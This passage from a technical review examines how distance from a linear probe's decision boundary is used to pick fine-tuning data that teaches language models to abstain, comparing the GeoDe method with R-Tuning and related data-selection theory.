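| Liu and colleagues | Normalised distance to token boundaries | Yes | No | No |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Difference between two answer logits | Yes | Yes | Accuracy by size of difference at fixed difficulty |

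A calibration plot for a logistic probe is a kind of error-by-distance plot, because each range of probabilities corresponds to a range of signed distances. But with ten bins of equal width, every probability above 0.9, or logit above about 2.2, falls in the same bin. An answer with a logit of 3 is grouped with one with a logit of 10, which is more than three times as far from the boundary. If accuracy fell again in the extreme tail, as it does when wrong answers are more spread out than right ones, the plot could easily fail to show it.

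A better test could use existing methods. A researcher would train the probe, fix the distance cutoffs, and then grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. For each distance bin on each side of the boundary, they would report the number of answers, the share that were correct, and a confidence interval. The bins should get narrower towards the tails, with separate figures for the farthest 10%, 5% and 1%. Plotting accuracy against distance for each topic would show where the model is often wrong even far from the boundary, and a second dataset would show whether the cutoffs work on other questions. Comparing these curves with ones for token probabilities and for a classifier that uses only the text would show whether the hidden states add predictive information in the tails.

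This test requires a moderate amount of data. If the true error rate in a bin is 5%, 500 answers measure it to within about 2 percentage points, and 50 answers to within about 6. Twenty bins of 500 would take 10,000 answers, slightly fewer than Alves and Vermeersch have already graded. Measuring the farthest 1% equally well would take 50,000 answers in total. An and colleagues have about 77,600 questions outside their probe's training set, so they could probably run most of this test by splitting their existing bins by the sign of the logit.

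## How is distance used to choose fine-tuning data, and does it help?

An and colleagues found that their probe was more accurate on questions farther from the boundary, and they used this pattern to choose data for abstention fine-tuning. Models trained on the farthest questions did better in most tests than models trained on other questions, but it is less clear that more accurate labels were the reason.

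### Labels based on one answer

Abstention fine-tuning requires labelling every training question "known" or "unknown". Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used the simplest rule in *R-Tuning*. They had the model answer each question once and labelled the question "known" if the answer matched the reference and "unknown" if it didn't. They then trained the model to give the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" for known questions and "I am unsure" for unknown ones. In a variant, they replaced the answers to unknown questions with an expression of uncertainty. An and colleagues' version of R-Tuning does the same, using "I don't know".

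Replacing the answers reduces the number of wrong answers the model gives. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions, half of which were unknown to it. When they used all the reference answers, the model got 43% of test questions right and 57% wrong. When they replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", it answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. That made it right on about 36% of all the test questions and wrong on 22%.

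But a single answer is a noisy basis for a label. A model can guess correctly, or give the right answer in a format that is marked wrong. Some questions also have no stable label. If a model answers each of two similar questions correctly half the time, one may be labeled "known" and the other "unknown" by chance. Training then pushes the model toward opposite responses to nearly identical hidden states. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this a static conflict. They found many such pairs in the last layer and argue that the conflicts make models refuse questions they could have answered.

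One remedy is to sample several answers to each question. Zhang and colleagues labeled questions by the entropy of ten sampled answers, calling the most uncertain half "unsure". This improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones in all six comparisons on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, but in only two of six on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also sampled ten answers, but counted a question as known only if all ten were right. A model that gets a question right nine times out of ten is therefore trained to answer it with "I don't know". They point out that each threshold for counting a question as known produces a different dataset, and that a higher threshold makes the model more conservative.

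### Filtering claims with a probe

Newman, Ravichander and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, used a probe to choose fine-tuning data. They had three models with about 7 billion parameters each write biographies, plot summaries and explanations of medical terms. They split each text into single claims, filtered out some of them, and merged the rest into a new training text. They used three filters: a logistic probe on a middle layer, a fact-checking model that compared each claim with a Wikipedia text, and, as a control, random selection. They limited all three filters to the same number of claims.

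The table shows the percentage of claims that the reference text supported when Mistral 7B wrote about new subjects.

| Fine-tuning data | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6 | 13.6 | 34.6 |
| Random claims | 53.4 | 52.1 | 41.1 |
| Claims the fact-checker accepted | 69.5 | 67.5 | 60.9 |
| Claims the probe accepted | 76.6 | 70.9 | 68.8 |

Filtering with the probe produced the best model even though the training data contained more errors. The fact-checker supported 86% of the claims in the probe-filtered biographies and, by definition, 100% of those in the set it had filtered itself. Newman and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate least when they train on claims they already "believe".

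To equalise the number of claims, Newman and colleagues ranked the accepted claims by the probe's probability and kept the highest, which is the same as keeping those with the largest signed distance. However, the probe also tended to score vaguer claims higher. For example, it accepted a claim that George Washington was taught the classics and rejected one that he was born at Popes Creek Landing. A model fine-tuned on vague claims will probably write vague claims, which are easier to get right. Equalising the number of claims doesn't control for this.

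The TriviaQA results fit this explanation. Trivia answers can't become much vaguer, and on TriviaQA the probe filter did slightly worse than the fact-checker, scoring 71.0 against 72.9 for Mistral and 64.8 against 65.8 for Llama 2. The Mistral scores varied by about 5 points between random seeds, so the two filters may be equally good.

### The GeoDe procedure

An and colleagues call their method GeoDe, short for Geometric Denoising. It works on whole questions instead of claims:

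1. The model answers the 10,000 TriviaQA questions reserved for the probe, and a second language model grades the answers.
2. The researchers train the probe on these grades, reading the hidden state at the end of either the question (TBG) or the model's answer (SLT).
3. They compute the distance from the probe's boundary for each of the other 77,622 training questions and keep the farthest 25%, or about 19,400.
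4. If a question is on the "known" side of the boundary, its training target is the reference answer. If it is on the "unknown" side, the target is "I don't know".
5. They fine-tune the model on these targets for three epochs, or passes through the data, with the usual next-token loss.

Step 4 doesn't use the model's own answers to the selected questions, because the probe supplies the labels. The TBG version therefore takes little compute. It needs 10,000 generated answers to train the probe, then a single pass over each remaining question. Sampling ten answers to each of those questions would take about 776,000 generations.

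The probe can still work when its training labels contain the noise the method is supposed to remove. Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped at random. A question whose correct label is "known" with probability η receives that label with probability 0.1 + 0.8η. That probability is one half exactly when η is one half, so the ideal boundary stays in the same place. A single lucky guess among 10,000 questions also has little effect on a linear probe.

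Filtering by distance can fail to remove systematic errors. If a model knows the answers to a certain type of question but nearly always formats them badly, the probe can learn to recognise that type and place it far from the boundary on the "unknown" side. GeoDe would then keep these questions and teach the model to refuse them.

### Three F1 scores

An and colleagues call a test question known if the original model answers it correctly, and unknown otherwise. They then count what the fine-tuned model does with each kind. Here is an invented example with 1,000 questions:

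| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (600) | N₁ = 480 | N₂ = 30 | N₃ = 90 |
| Unknown (400) | not counted | N₄ = 120 | N₅ = 280 |

The first score, F1ans, measures helpfulness. Its recall is the share of known questions that the model still gets right, N₁/(N₁ + N₂ + N₃) = 0.80. Its precision is the share of counted answers that are right, N₁/(N₁ + N₂ + N₄) = 0.76. F1ans is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.78.

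F1abs measures abstention in the same way. The model declines 0.70 of the unknown questions (N₅/(N₄ + N₅)), and 0.76 of its refusals are on unknown questions (N₅/(N₃ + N₅)), so F1abs is 0.73. The overall score, F1rel, is the harmonic mean of F1ans and F1abs, here 0.75, so it is zero for a model that always or never abstains.

The test labels also come from one answer per question, so they include lucky guesses and formatting failures. This limits every method's score but doesn't obviously favor any method. Grading errors are probably a minor problem. An and colleagues compared their grader with a second model, and agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.83 and 0.96 on the four test sets.

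### Results on four sets of questions

An and colleagues compare GeoDe with R-Tuning and with Probe-Tuning, which they adapted from Newman and colleagues. R-Tuning labels a random set of questions by whether the model answered each one correctly. Probe-Tuning also uses a random set but labels the questions with the probe. The table gives F1rel multiplied by 100, averaged over three seeds. Only TriviaQA resembles the training data. Natural Questions (NQ) contains search-engine queries, SciQ contains science exam questions, and SimpleQA contains factual questions that its makers chose to be hard for GPT-4.

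| Model | Test set | R-Tuning | Probe-Tuning, TBG | GeoDe, TBG | Probe-Tuning, SLT | GeoDe, SLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 74.4 | 75.7 | 77.1 | 73.4 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | NQ | 58.7 | 62.5 | 64.0 | 56.9 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | SciQ | 63.5 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimpleQA | 25.4 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 75.0 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
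| Qwen3-8B | NQ | 58.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 58.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | SciQ | 59.3 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 | 20.6 | 22.8 |

Probe-Tuning is the most useful comparison because it shares GeoDe's source of labels but differs in which questions it uses. GeoDe scored higher in all 16 comparisons at the same token position, by 0.3 to 8.1 points, with a median of about 2. Taking labels from the probe didn't help by itself, since Probe-Tuning beat R-Tuning in seven comparisons, lost in eight and tied in one. The improvement therefore seems to come from the choice of questions. The 16 comparisons are not independent, though, because they come from four pairs of training setups, each tested on four datasets.

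GeoDe also beat R-Tuning with smaller models, on all four test sets with Qwen3-4B and on three of the four with Qwen3-1.7B. The exception was NQ, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 53.8 with GeoDe and 54.1 with R-Tuning. An and colleagues nevertheless write that GeoDe did better on every dataset at both sizes.

The results are also mixed when the model receives retrieved passages with the question. With passages that contain the right answer and no added distractors, the TBG version of GeoDe scored 61.8, below R-Tuning's 63.7, while the SLT version scored 69.3. The TBG version made fewer errors than R-Tuning (9.2% of questions against 11.8%) but also gave fewer right answers (51.5% against 61.0%). With distracting passages added, both versions beat R-Tuning.

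An and colleagues also tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions, such as questions about invented entities. Qwen3-8B abstained more often with GeoDe than with Probe-Tuning in five of six comparisons, but Llama 3 8B abstained less often with GeoDe in five of six. These tests are weak evidence about knowledge boundaries, because a model that refused every question would get a perfect score.

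### Farthest, middle and nearest questions

The most direct test of distance uses Qwen3-8B and three training sets of equal size: the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary, the nearest quarter, and a quarter from the middle. The table shows the TBG results alongside results for a random set and a filter based on repeated sampling.

| Training questions | F1ans, TriviaQA | F1abs, TriviaQA | F1rel, TriviaQA | F1rel, NQ |
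|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest quarter | 77.7 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.9 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| Nearest quarter | 75.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 58.0 |
| Random (Probe-Tuning) | 75.0 | 71.7 | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| Same result in all ten samples | 75.5 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 60.0 |

F1rel falls steadily from the farthest quarter to the nearest on both datasets. On TriviaQA, the random set did no better than the nearest quarter. This is harder to explain, because a random set should contain questions from every distance and score close to the middle quarter. The set's size may be part of the reason, but An and colleagues don't report it.

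With the SLT version, F1rel on TriviaQA was 75.6 for the farthest quarter, 74.1 for the middle and 70.5 for the nearest. The middle quarter's figures (75.4, 72.8 and 74.1 on TriviaQA; 50.1, 69.2 and 58.1 on NQ) are identical to those for Probe-Tuning SLT in the main results, although the training sets were different. The paper doesn't comment on the match. The comparison between the farthest and nearest quarters doesn't depend on the middle quarter's figures.

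The last row of the table is R-Tuning-01, which keeps a question only if the model gets it right in all ten sampled answers or wrong in all ten. It needs no probe and is the strongest competitor in the paper. It gained 1.2 points over ordinary R-Tuning on TriviaQA and 1.3 on NQ, a little under half of what GeoDe TBG gained. An and colleagues describe it as inferior to their method, but it beat GeoDe SLT on TriviaQA, 76.2 to 75.6, and tied with it on NQ. Distance may therefore help mainly by finding, with little compute, questions that the model consistently gets right or wrong.

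### How many questions to keep

An and colleagues also varied the share of questions they kept, again with Qwen3-8B. The figures are F1rel.

| Share kept | Questions (approx.) | TriviaQA | NQ | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 4,900 | 68.1 | 52.6 | 51.6 | 19.1 |
| 12.5% | 9,700 | 73.4 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 20.4 |
| 25% | 19,400 | 77.6 | 61.6 | 59.8 | 21.7 |
| 50% | 38,800 | 75.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 | 20.9 |
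| 75% | 58,200 | 75.4 | 58.9 | 59.9 | 20.6 |

Keeping 25% of the data was best on every dataset except SciQ. An and colleagues suggest that smaller sets have too little data and larger ones include too much noise from near the boundary. The experiment can't confirm this, because changing the share of data kept also changes the amount of data and the length of training. With three epochs and 16 questions per update, the smallest set gives about 900 updates and the largest about 10,900. Training on random sets of the same sizes would show how much of each change in results comes from quantity alone.

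The decline after the peak also fits the noise explanation poorly. Going from 25% to 50% adds questions that are still fairly far from the boundary, and F1rel on TriviaQA falls by 2.0 points. Going from 50% to 75% adds questions much closer to the boundary, which should have noisier labels, but F1rel falls by only 0.2 points. The benefit of extra data could offset some of the harm from noisy labels, but it would have to offset more in the second step than in the first.

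The sweep uses the same test questions as the main results. If An and colleagues chose 25% because it scored best in the sweep, the main results for Qwen3-8B are slightly inflated.

### What else could explain the gains?

The three quarters may contain different shares of "I don't know" targets, but An and colleagues don't report the share in each. When they raised the proportion of "known" targets from about 20% to 80%, with 20,000 training questions, the model abstained less and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

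The difference in proportions can be roughly estimated by assuming that the signed distances follow a bell curve and that the share of questions on the "known" side equals the model's accuracy on the training set. For Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy is 55%, 60% of the farthest quarter and 51% of the nearest would be on the "known" side. For Llama 3 8B, whose accuracy is 66%, the figures would be 81% and 53%. The real distances may not follow a bell curve, so the imbalance could be larger or smaller.

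Changing how readily a model abstains can shift F1rel by several points, even if the model gets no better at distinguishing known questions from unknown ones. For example, suppose a model faces 600 known and 400 unknown questions and has a Gaussian signal with standard deviation 1 and mean 0.75 for known questions and −0.75 for unknown ones. The model answers when the signal exceeds a threshold, and all its answers to known questions are correct.

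| Threshold | Known questions answered | Unknown questions answered | F1ans | F1abs | F1rel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 52% | 7% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| −0.7 | 93% | 48% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.7 lowers F1rel by about 5 points, slightly more than the 4.4-point gap between the farthest and nearest quarters on TriviaQA. The lower threshold also raises F1ans, whereas training Qwen3-8B on the nearest quarter instead of the farthest lowered its F1ans by 2.5 points and its F1abs by 6.2. The model trained on the nearest quarter probably answered too readily, but it also seems to have been worse at separating known questions from unknown ones.

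Difficulty is another possible explanation. The farthest questions on the "known" side are probably the easiest, and those on the "unknown" side the most obscure. Gekhman and colleagues show that difficulty can affect fine-tuning even when every label is right. They trained models on equal numbers of questions from different levels of knowledge. Training on questions that the model got right with some prompts but not others gave a test accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for questions it always got right. Their models never learned to abstain, so this doesn't contradict GeoDe's results, but it shows that the most certain examples aren't always the best for fine-tuning.

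Wrong labels could also do harm by teaching the model answers it didn't have, which happens when GeoDe's probe mistakenly puts a question on the "known" side. The nearest quarter should contain more of these questions, because the probe is wrong more often there. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning such answers makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew. In their linear fit, accuracy fell by 0.8 points for every tenth of the training set that consisted of newly learned unknown facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. However, most of the damage in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment came after five to ten epochs, and GeoDe uses three.

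Two other studies kept the size of the training set and the mix of targets constant, with one known question for every four "I don't know" targets. Both scored models by the percentage of right answers minus a penalty for wrong ones. The penalty is the percentage of wrong answers multiplied by the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, so the original model scores zero.

For fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent answers. On TriviaQA, this raised Llama 2 7B's score from 19.7 to 21.1 but lowered Llama 3 8B's from 18.8 to 12.8. On MMLU, it raised Llama 3 8B's score from 20.4 to 27.2. Choosing questions by confidence can therefore improve a model's score on one dataset and lower it on another.

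Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, varied only which known questions went into the fine-tuning set. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, they chose the questions on which the model gave the right answer the highest probability, a random set, or those with the lowest probability. The scores were 36.4, 20.0 and 12.9, respectively. This is stronger evidence for choosing confident examples, because neither the size of the set nor its mix of targets can explain the difference. But the model also refused 43% of questions in the first case and only 11% in the last, even though the mix of targets was the same. The questions with the highest probability are also the easiest, so the comparison can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of label quality.

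The last problem is random variation, because An and colleagues average over three seeds but don't report the spread. If individual runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of 0.8 points. The 4.4-point gap between the farthest and nearest quarters would then be clear, but GeoDe's 1.4-point lead over the ten-sample filter would not. With a standard deviation of 3 points, even the larger gap would be uncertain. Newman and colleagues' standard deviations on TriviaQA ranged from 0.4 to 6.4 points, although their pipeline had more random steps. The farthest quarter did beat the nearest by 3.4 to 5.1 points at both token positions and on both datasets, which is reassuring.

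### An experiment to separate the explanations

A researcher could test whether distance measures label quality by first sampling ten answers to every question outside the probe's training set. This gives each question a success rate that doesn't depend on the probe. The researcher could then divide the questions into four groups:

| | All ten right or all ten wrong | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
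| Far from the boundary | A | B |
| Near the boundary | C | D |

The next step is to fine-tune a model on each group, with the same number of questions, share of "I don't know" targets and number of updates. The labels should come from the majority of the ten answers, not from the probe. Groups A and C would then have equally reliable labels and, as far as ten samples can show, equally difficult questions. If the models trained on A and C performed equally well and those trained on B and D performed worse, distance would be useful mainly as a substitute for consistency. If the model trained on A still outperformed the one trained on C, some other property of distant questions would have to explain the difference.

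Two further comparisons would measure the effect of wrong labels directly. One is to train one model on the nearest quarter with the probe's labels and another on the same questions with labels from the ten answers. If the mix of targets is also the same, any improvement must come from the labels. The other comparison is to add errors to the farthest quarter until it has as many as the nearest. For example, if the probe is wrong on 8% of the farthest questions and 42% of the nearest, the researcher would flip correct labels on 34% of the farthest questions, half in each direction. If the resulting model was still much better than one trained on the nearest quarter, label errors could not be the whole explanation.

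The researcher should compare the models at equal rates of abstention so that differences in caution don't affect the results. One way is to rank the test questions by the probability each model gives to "I don't know" and measure accuracy on the same share of questions for each. Five seeds for each of the eight training sets would take 40 fine-tuning runs, most of them no larger than the runs An and colleagues have already done.

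## Why keep samples far from the boundary rather than near it?

An and colleagues fine-tune on the questions farthest from the probe's boundary, which worked better than using the nearest ones. Active learning, a much older method, picks the examples nearest the boundary because a person labels them, and those labels help most where the classifier is likely to be wrong. Distant examples suit self-training because the model labels its own training data and is more likely to label those examples correctly.

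### Labels from people and labels from the probe

Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, tested a method they called uncertainty sampling on 319,463 Associated Press headlines. The task was to recognise headlines on a rare topic, such as Burma. They started with three headlines on the topic. In each of 249 rounds, their classifier estimated the probability that each headline was on the topic, and they added four headlines with probabilities close to 0.5 to the training set. They labeled these headlines using the agency's keywords in place of a human labeler.

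For the Burma category, 999 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling gave an F1 of 0.65. The same number gave 0.20 when Lewis and Gale chose the headlines with the highest probabilities instead, a rule they note tends to pick redundant examples. Random sampling sometimes needed 500 times as many labels to match uncertainty sampling. Tong and Koller (2001) applied uncertainty sampling to support vector machines by requesting the label of the example nearest the hyperplane.

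An invented example shows why the source of the labels matters. Suppose a probe's labels are right 55% of the time near its boundary and 95% of the time far from it, and we take 1,000 questions from each region. The near questions are spread evenly within 0.2 units of the boundary on both sides, and the far questions are all more than 2 units away.

| | 1,000 near questions | 1,000 far questions |
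|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, if the probe supplies them | 450 | 50 |
| Probe mistakes corrected, if a person supplies correct labels | 450 | 50 |
| Verdicts that change if the boundary moves by 0.1 | 250 | 0 |

The probe makes nine times as many mistakes in the near batch as in the far batch. Each mistake becomes a wrong label in self-training, where the probe supplies the labels, and a correction in active learning, where a person does. Only the near batch provides information about whether to move the boundary by 0.1, because the move changes no verdicts in the far batch.

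The probe's own labels can't provide that information, because they always agree with the boundary that produced them, even if it is wrong. Labels from careless people would be more useful. Suppose one of the two boundary positions is right about all 250 questions, and independent annotators have only a 55% chance of labeling each question correctly. The right position would still have about a 94% chance of agreeing with most of their labels.

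Correct labels near the boundary aren't always useful either, because when the model gets a question right about half the time, the grade of a single answer is mostly chance. Lewis and Gale describe theoretical results in which the error falls exponentially with the number of labels, but those results assume that the data has no noise and that a perfect classifier exists.

### Keeping hard or easy examples when the labels are correct

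Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked a different question, which is what to discard from a dataset that already has labels. They analyzed a linear model with these steps:

1. Draw P random inputs from a Gaussian distribution, each with N coordinates. A fixed "teacher" with weights T labels each input x with y = 1 or −1, the sign of T·x.
2. Train a linear probe briefly on these examples to get weights J. (In the mathematical analysis, J is a random vector at a fixed angle to T.)
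3. Compute each example's margin, y(J·x). Examples with large margins are easy and those with small margins are hard.
4. Keep a fraction of the examples, train a new linear classifier on them, and measure its error on new inputs.

Keeping the hard examples works better when P is large compared with N, and keeping the easy ones works better when P is small. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples give coarse information about the boundary, which a classifier needs first, and hard examples give the fine detail. They saw the same switch when they trained an image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

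The theory's advice to keep hard examples depends heavily on its assumption that there is no label noise. A wrong label reverses the sign of the margin, so mislabeled examples look like the hardest ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 labels are wrong and the probe points in exactly the right direction. Only the 500 mislabeled examples then have negative margins, so keeping the hardest 1,000 examples would keep all of them and raise the share of wrong labels from 5% to 50%.

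An inaccurate probe also limits how much data one can usefully discard. With plentiful data, Sorscher and colleagues found no further benefit from keeping less than 24% of the examples when the probe was 10 degrees from the teacher, or less than 46% when it was 20 degrees away.

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, worked out the best selection for a similar model trained with squared error. If the labels and the selection direction are both perfect and P is much larger than N, it is best to keep about 2N examples in a thin band close to the boundary but not touching it. With 100 examples per coordinate, the paper's formulas give an error of 2.4% for training on everything and 0.23% for training on the best 2%. Part of this gain comes from the choice of loss, because without selection the error under squared loss falls only as the inverse square root of the amount of data, more slowly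 than in Sorscher and colleagues' model.

Dohmatob proves that when P is much smaller than N, it is best to keep only the easiest 54% of examples if the selection direction is perfect. If the direction is poor, it is best to keep them all.

These results don't apply directly to GeoDe, because An and colleagues fine-tune a language model with billions of weights rather than a linear classifier on hidden states. They have about 19 questions for each number in a hidden state, which seems plentiful, but we can't use that ratio to judge whether their data are plentiful or scarce in the theory's sense. Their labels are also imperfect.

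### When the labels are imperfect

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, add imperfect labels to the linear model. They use separate weight vectors for the truth, the classifier that labels the data and the classifier that selects it. Assuming plentiful data, a fixed share of examples to keep and a nearly perfect selector, they prove that it is best to keep the examples nearest the selector's boundary if the labeler is also nearly perfect, and the farthest if the labeler is imperfect.

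Examples far from the boundary are less likely to be mislabeled. Suppose the labeler's boundary is tilted 30 degrees from the true one, so one label in six is wrong. The mislabeled examples all lie in the wedges between the two boundaries, and most are close to both. With Gaussian inputs, 39% of labels are wrong in the quarter of examples nearest the true boundary, compared with 0.7% in the farthest quarter.

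GeoDe doesn't fit this theorem, because one probe supplies both the labels and the distances. If that probe is the one with the 30-degree tilt, then by symmetry the label error rates are again 39% in the quarter nearest its boundary and 0.7% in the farthest. But in the linear model with unlimited data, training a new linear classifier on the farthest quarter instead of the nearest doesn't make it more accurate, even though far fewer of the labels are wrong. The labels in both quarters agree perfectly with the probe's boundary, so a classifier trained on either one learns that boundary and gets one new example in six wrong.

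A fine-tuned language model can generalise in ways that a linear classifier can't, so it may benefit from the cleaner labels. The lower error rate far from the boundary therefore can't by itself explain why GeoDe works.

Dohmatob and colleagues ran an experiment on ImageNet, a large image dataset, that is closer to GeoDe because one model both labeled and selected the images. Keeping the easy images worked better when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. The case for keeping examples near the boundary therefore gets stronger as the labels improve.

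### Four selection methods for language models

Recent methods for language models also differ in where the training targets come from. *Low-Confidence Gold* (Cai, Li and Dong, 2025) selects training examples from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions that already have responses. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2025) has a model write five solutions to each problem and trains it to prefer the ones it rates most likely to be correct. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation* (Chen and Li, 2026) trains a model to match the predictions it makes when its prompt includes similar questions and the model's own solutions to them.

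*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) is the only one of the four papers that uses a linear probe. Galatolo and Beloucif trained the probe on 500 pairs of responses labeled with the response people preferred, used it to label up to 50,000 more pairs, and then trained a language model on the results.

| Study | What the score measures | What it keeps | Source of targets | Result |
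|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | How clearly an instruction belongs to one topic cluster | 6,000 low-confidence instructions | Existing responses | Mistral 7B scored 4.89 to 5.09 on MT-Bench, against 4.31 for 6,000 random instructions |
| Jang and colleagues | The model's probability that its reasoning and answer are correct | Every problem, with a preference for confident solutions | The model | Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.0 to 3.1 points on four benchmarks |
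| Chen and Li | The number of different neurons that contribute strongly to an answer | The 20% of questions with the fewest | The model, with examples in its prompt | Qwen3-4B changed by −0.1 to +2.9 points in four sciences |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Which response in a pair the probe scores higher | Every pair | The probe | Beat training on the 500 human labels alone for four of five models |

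Cai and colleagues can keep low-confidence samples safely because their score is unrelated to whether a response is correct. They train a small classifier on the most typical instructions in each topic cluster, then keep the instructions it classifies with low confidence. This probably selects unusual instructions without selecting bad responses. Their method beats random selection on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, but they don't report results for the highest-confidence instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that keeping low-confidence instructions works better than keeping high-confidence ones.

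Galatolo and Beloucif label whichever response has the higher probe score as preferred, however small the difference, and don't filter by probe confidence. They tested filtering and report that it made the labels only marginally more precise while shrinking the dataset. Their study is evidence that probe labels can be useful for training, but it doesn't support keeping only distant samples.

It also shows that noisy labels can be worth keeping. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, the probe agreed with the human labels only 58% to 62% of the time. Human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time. Even so, training on the probe's labels worked about as well as training on between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels.

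Another option is to keep uncertain pairs and use a training method that tolerates errors. Galatolo and Beloucif tried label smoothing, which makes the training loss allow for some wrong labels, on their smallest model. Without smoothing, the model trained on probe labels won or tied 37% of comparisons with one trained on all 50,000 human labels. With strong smoothing, it won or tied 67%, though many of those were ties.

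### What it costs to keep only distant samples

Distant samples may teach a model little it doesn't already know. Chen and Li's model already answered 98% to 99% of their selected chemistry and biology questions correctly. Training on them changed test accuracy by −0.08 points in chemistry and +0.04 in biology. In materials science, where the model got 92% of the selected questions right, the gain was 2.3 points. Physics doesn't fit the pattern, because the model got 96% right and still gained 2.9 points. Chen and Li also trained on the questions with the most active neurons, which the model gets wrong more often. Those questions helped in some subjects too, and neither selection method was consistently better.

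The selected questions can also differ from those the model must answer later. Chen and Li's model got 98% of its selected chemistry questions right but only 72% of the test questions. Training only on distant samples leaves out borderline questions, so the model's behavior on them depends entirely on how it generalises from clear cases.

Selecting samples by score can also upset the balance of topics. All the scores that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet made class imbalance worse, and they had to correct for this to maintain performance. For GeoDe, this means checking the balance of topics as well as the share of "I don't know" targets.

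These problems grow as a researcher keeps less data. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selection by score is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% of a dataset or less, and GeoDe keeps 25%. The limit may be lower for fine-tuning. A pretrained image model that Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 performed as well as or better than it did when fine-tuned on the full set.

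The most serious drawback is that training can reinforce confident mistakes. In the invented example above, 50 of the 1,000 questions far from the boundary have wrong labels, and a stricter distance cutoff might not remove them. If they come from a group of questions where confidence predicts error, a stricter cutoff could increase their share.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their results suggest it is real. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, training raised the model's average confidence in its reasoning from 0.84 to 0.95, but the share of its reasoning that a stronger model judged correct rose only from 79.2% to 81.5%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore grew from about 5 points to about 13.

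### When to use each method

The choice depends mainly on who supplies the labels and whether anyone can check them:

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| A person or reliable grader will label a limited number of examples | Near the boundary, unless the outcomes there are mostly chance |
| Every example already has a reliable label, and data are plentiful | Near the boundary |
| Every example already has a reliable label, and data are scarce | Far from the boundary, or everything if the probe is poor |
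| The probe supplies the labels, and checking them is impractical | Far from the boundary, with a balance of topics |
| The probe supplies the labels, but accuracy hardly rises with distance | Everything, with a training method that tolerates errors |

GeoDe uses the probe's labels, but An and colleagues could check them by sampling, because TriviaQA has reference answers. Sampling ten answers to each question in the quarter nearest the boundary would take about 194,000 generations, which is a lot of compute but requires no human labeling. The case for keeping only distant questions is therefore weaker here than in tasks without known answers, and the reason to do so is mainly to save compute.

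A researcher could also combine the two approaches by using the probe to label distant questions and sampled answers to label those near the boundary, leaving out near questions with mixed results. Grading a few hundred distant questions from each topic would help find the probe's confident mistakes before the language model learns them.

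## What happens to the score on questions unlike the probe's training data?

Choosing questions by distance makes sense only if distance means the same thing for those questions as for the probe's training questions. This assumption is reasonable in GeoDe, where both sets come from TriviaQA. It often fails on other kinds of questions, because a hidden state can lie far from the boundary when it is unlike anything in the training set, and because the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones can change between datasets.

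### Distance from the boundary and distance from the training data

Suppose hidden states have only two coordinates. In the training set, half the answers are right. The right answers are centered at (1, 0) and the wrong ones at (−1, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in both coordinates. The ideal probe then has w = (2, 0) and b = 0, so its logit is twice the first coordinate.

| Hidden state | Distance from the boundary | Distance from the nearer class average | Probability of "correct" |
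|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| (1, 20) | 1 | 20 | 0.88 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 5 | 0.999994 |

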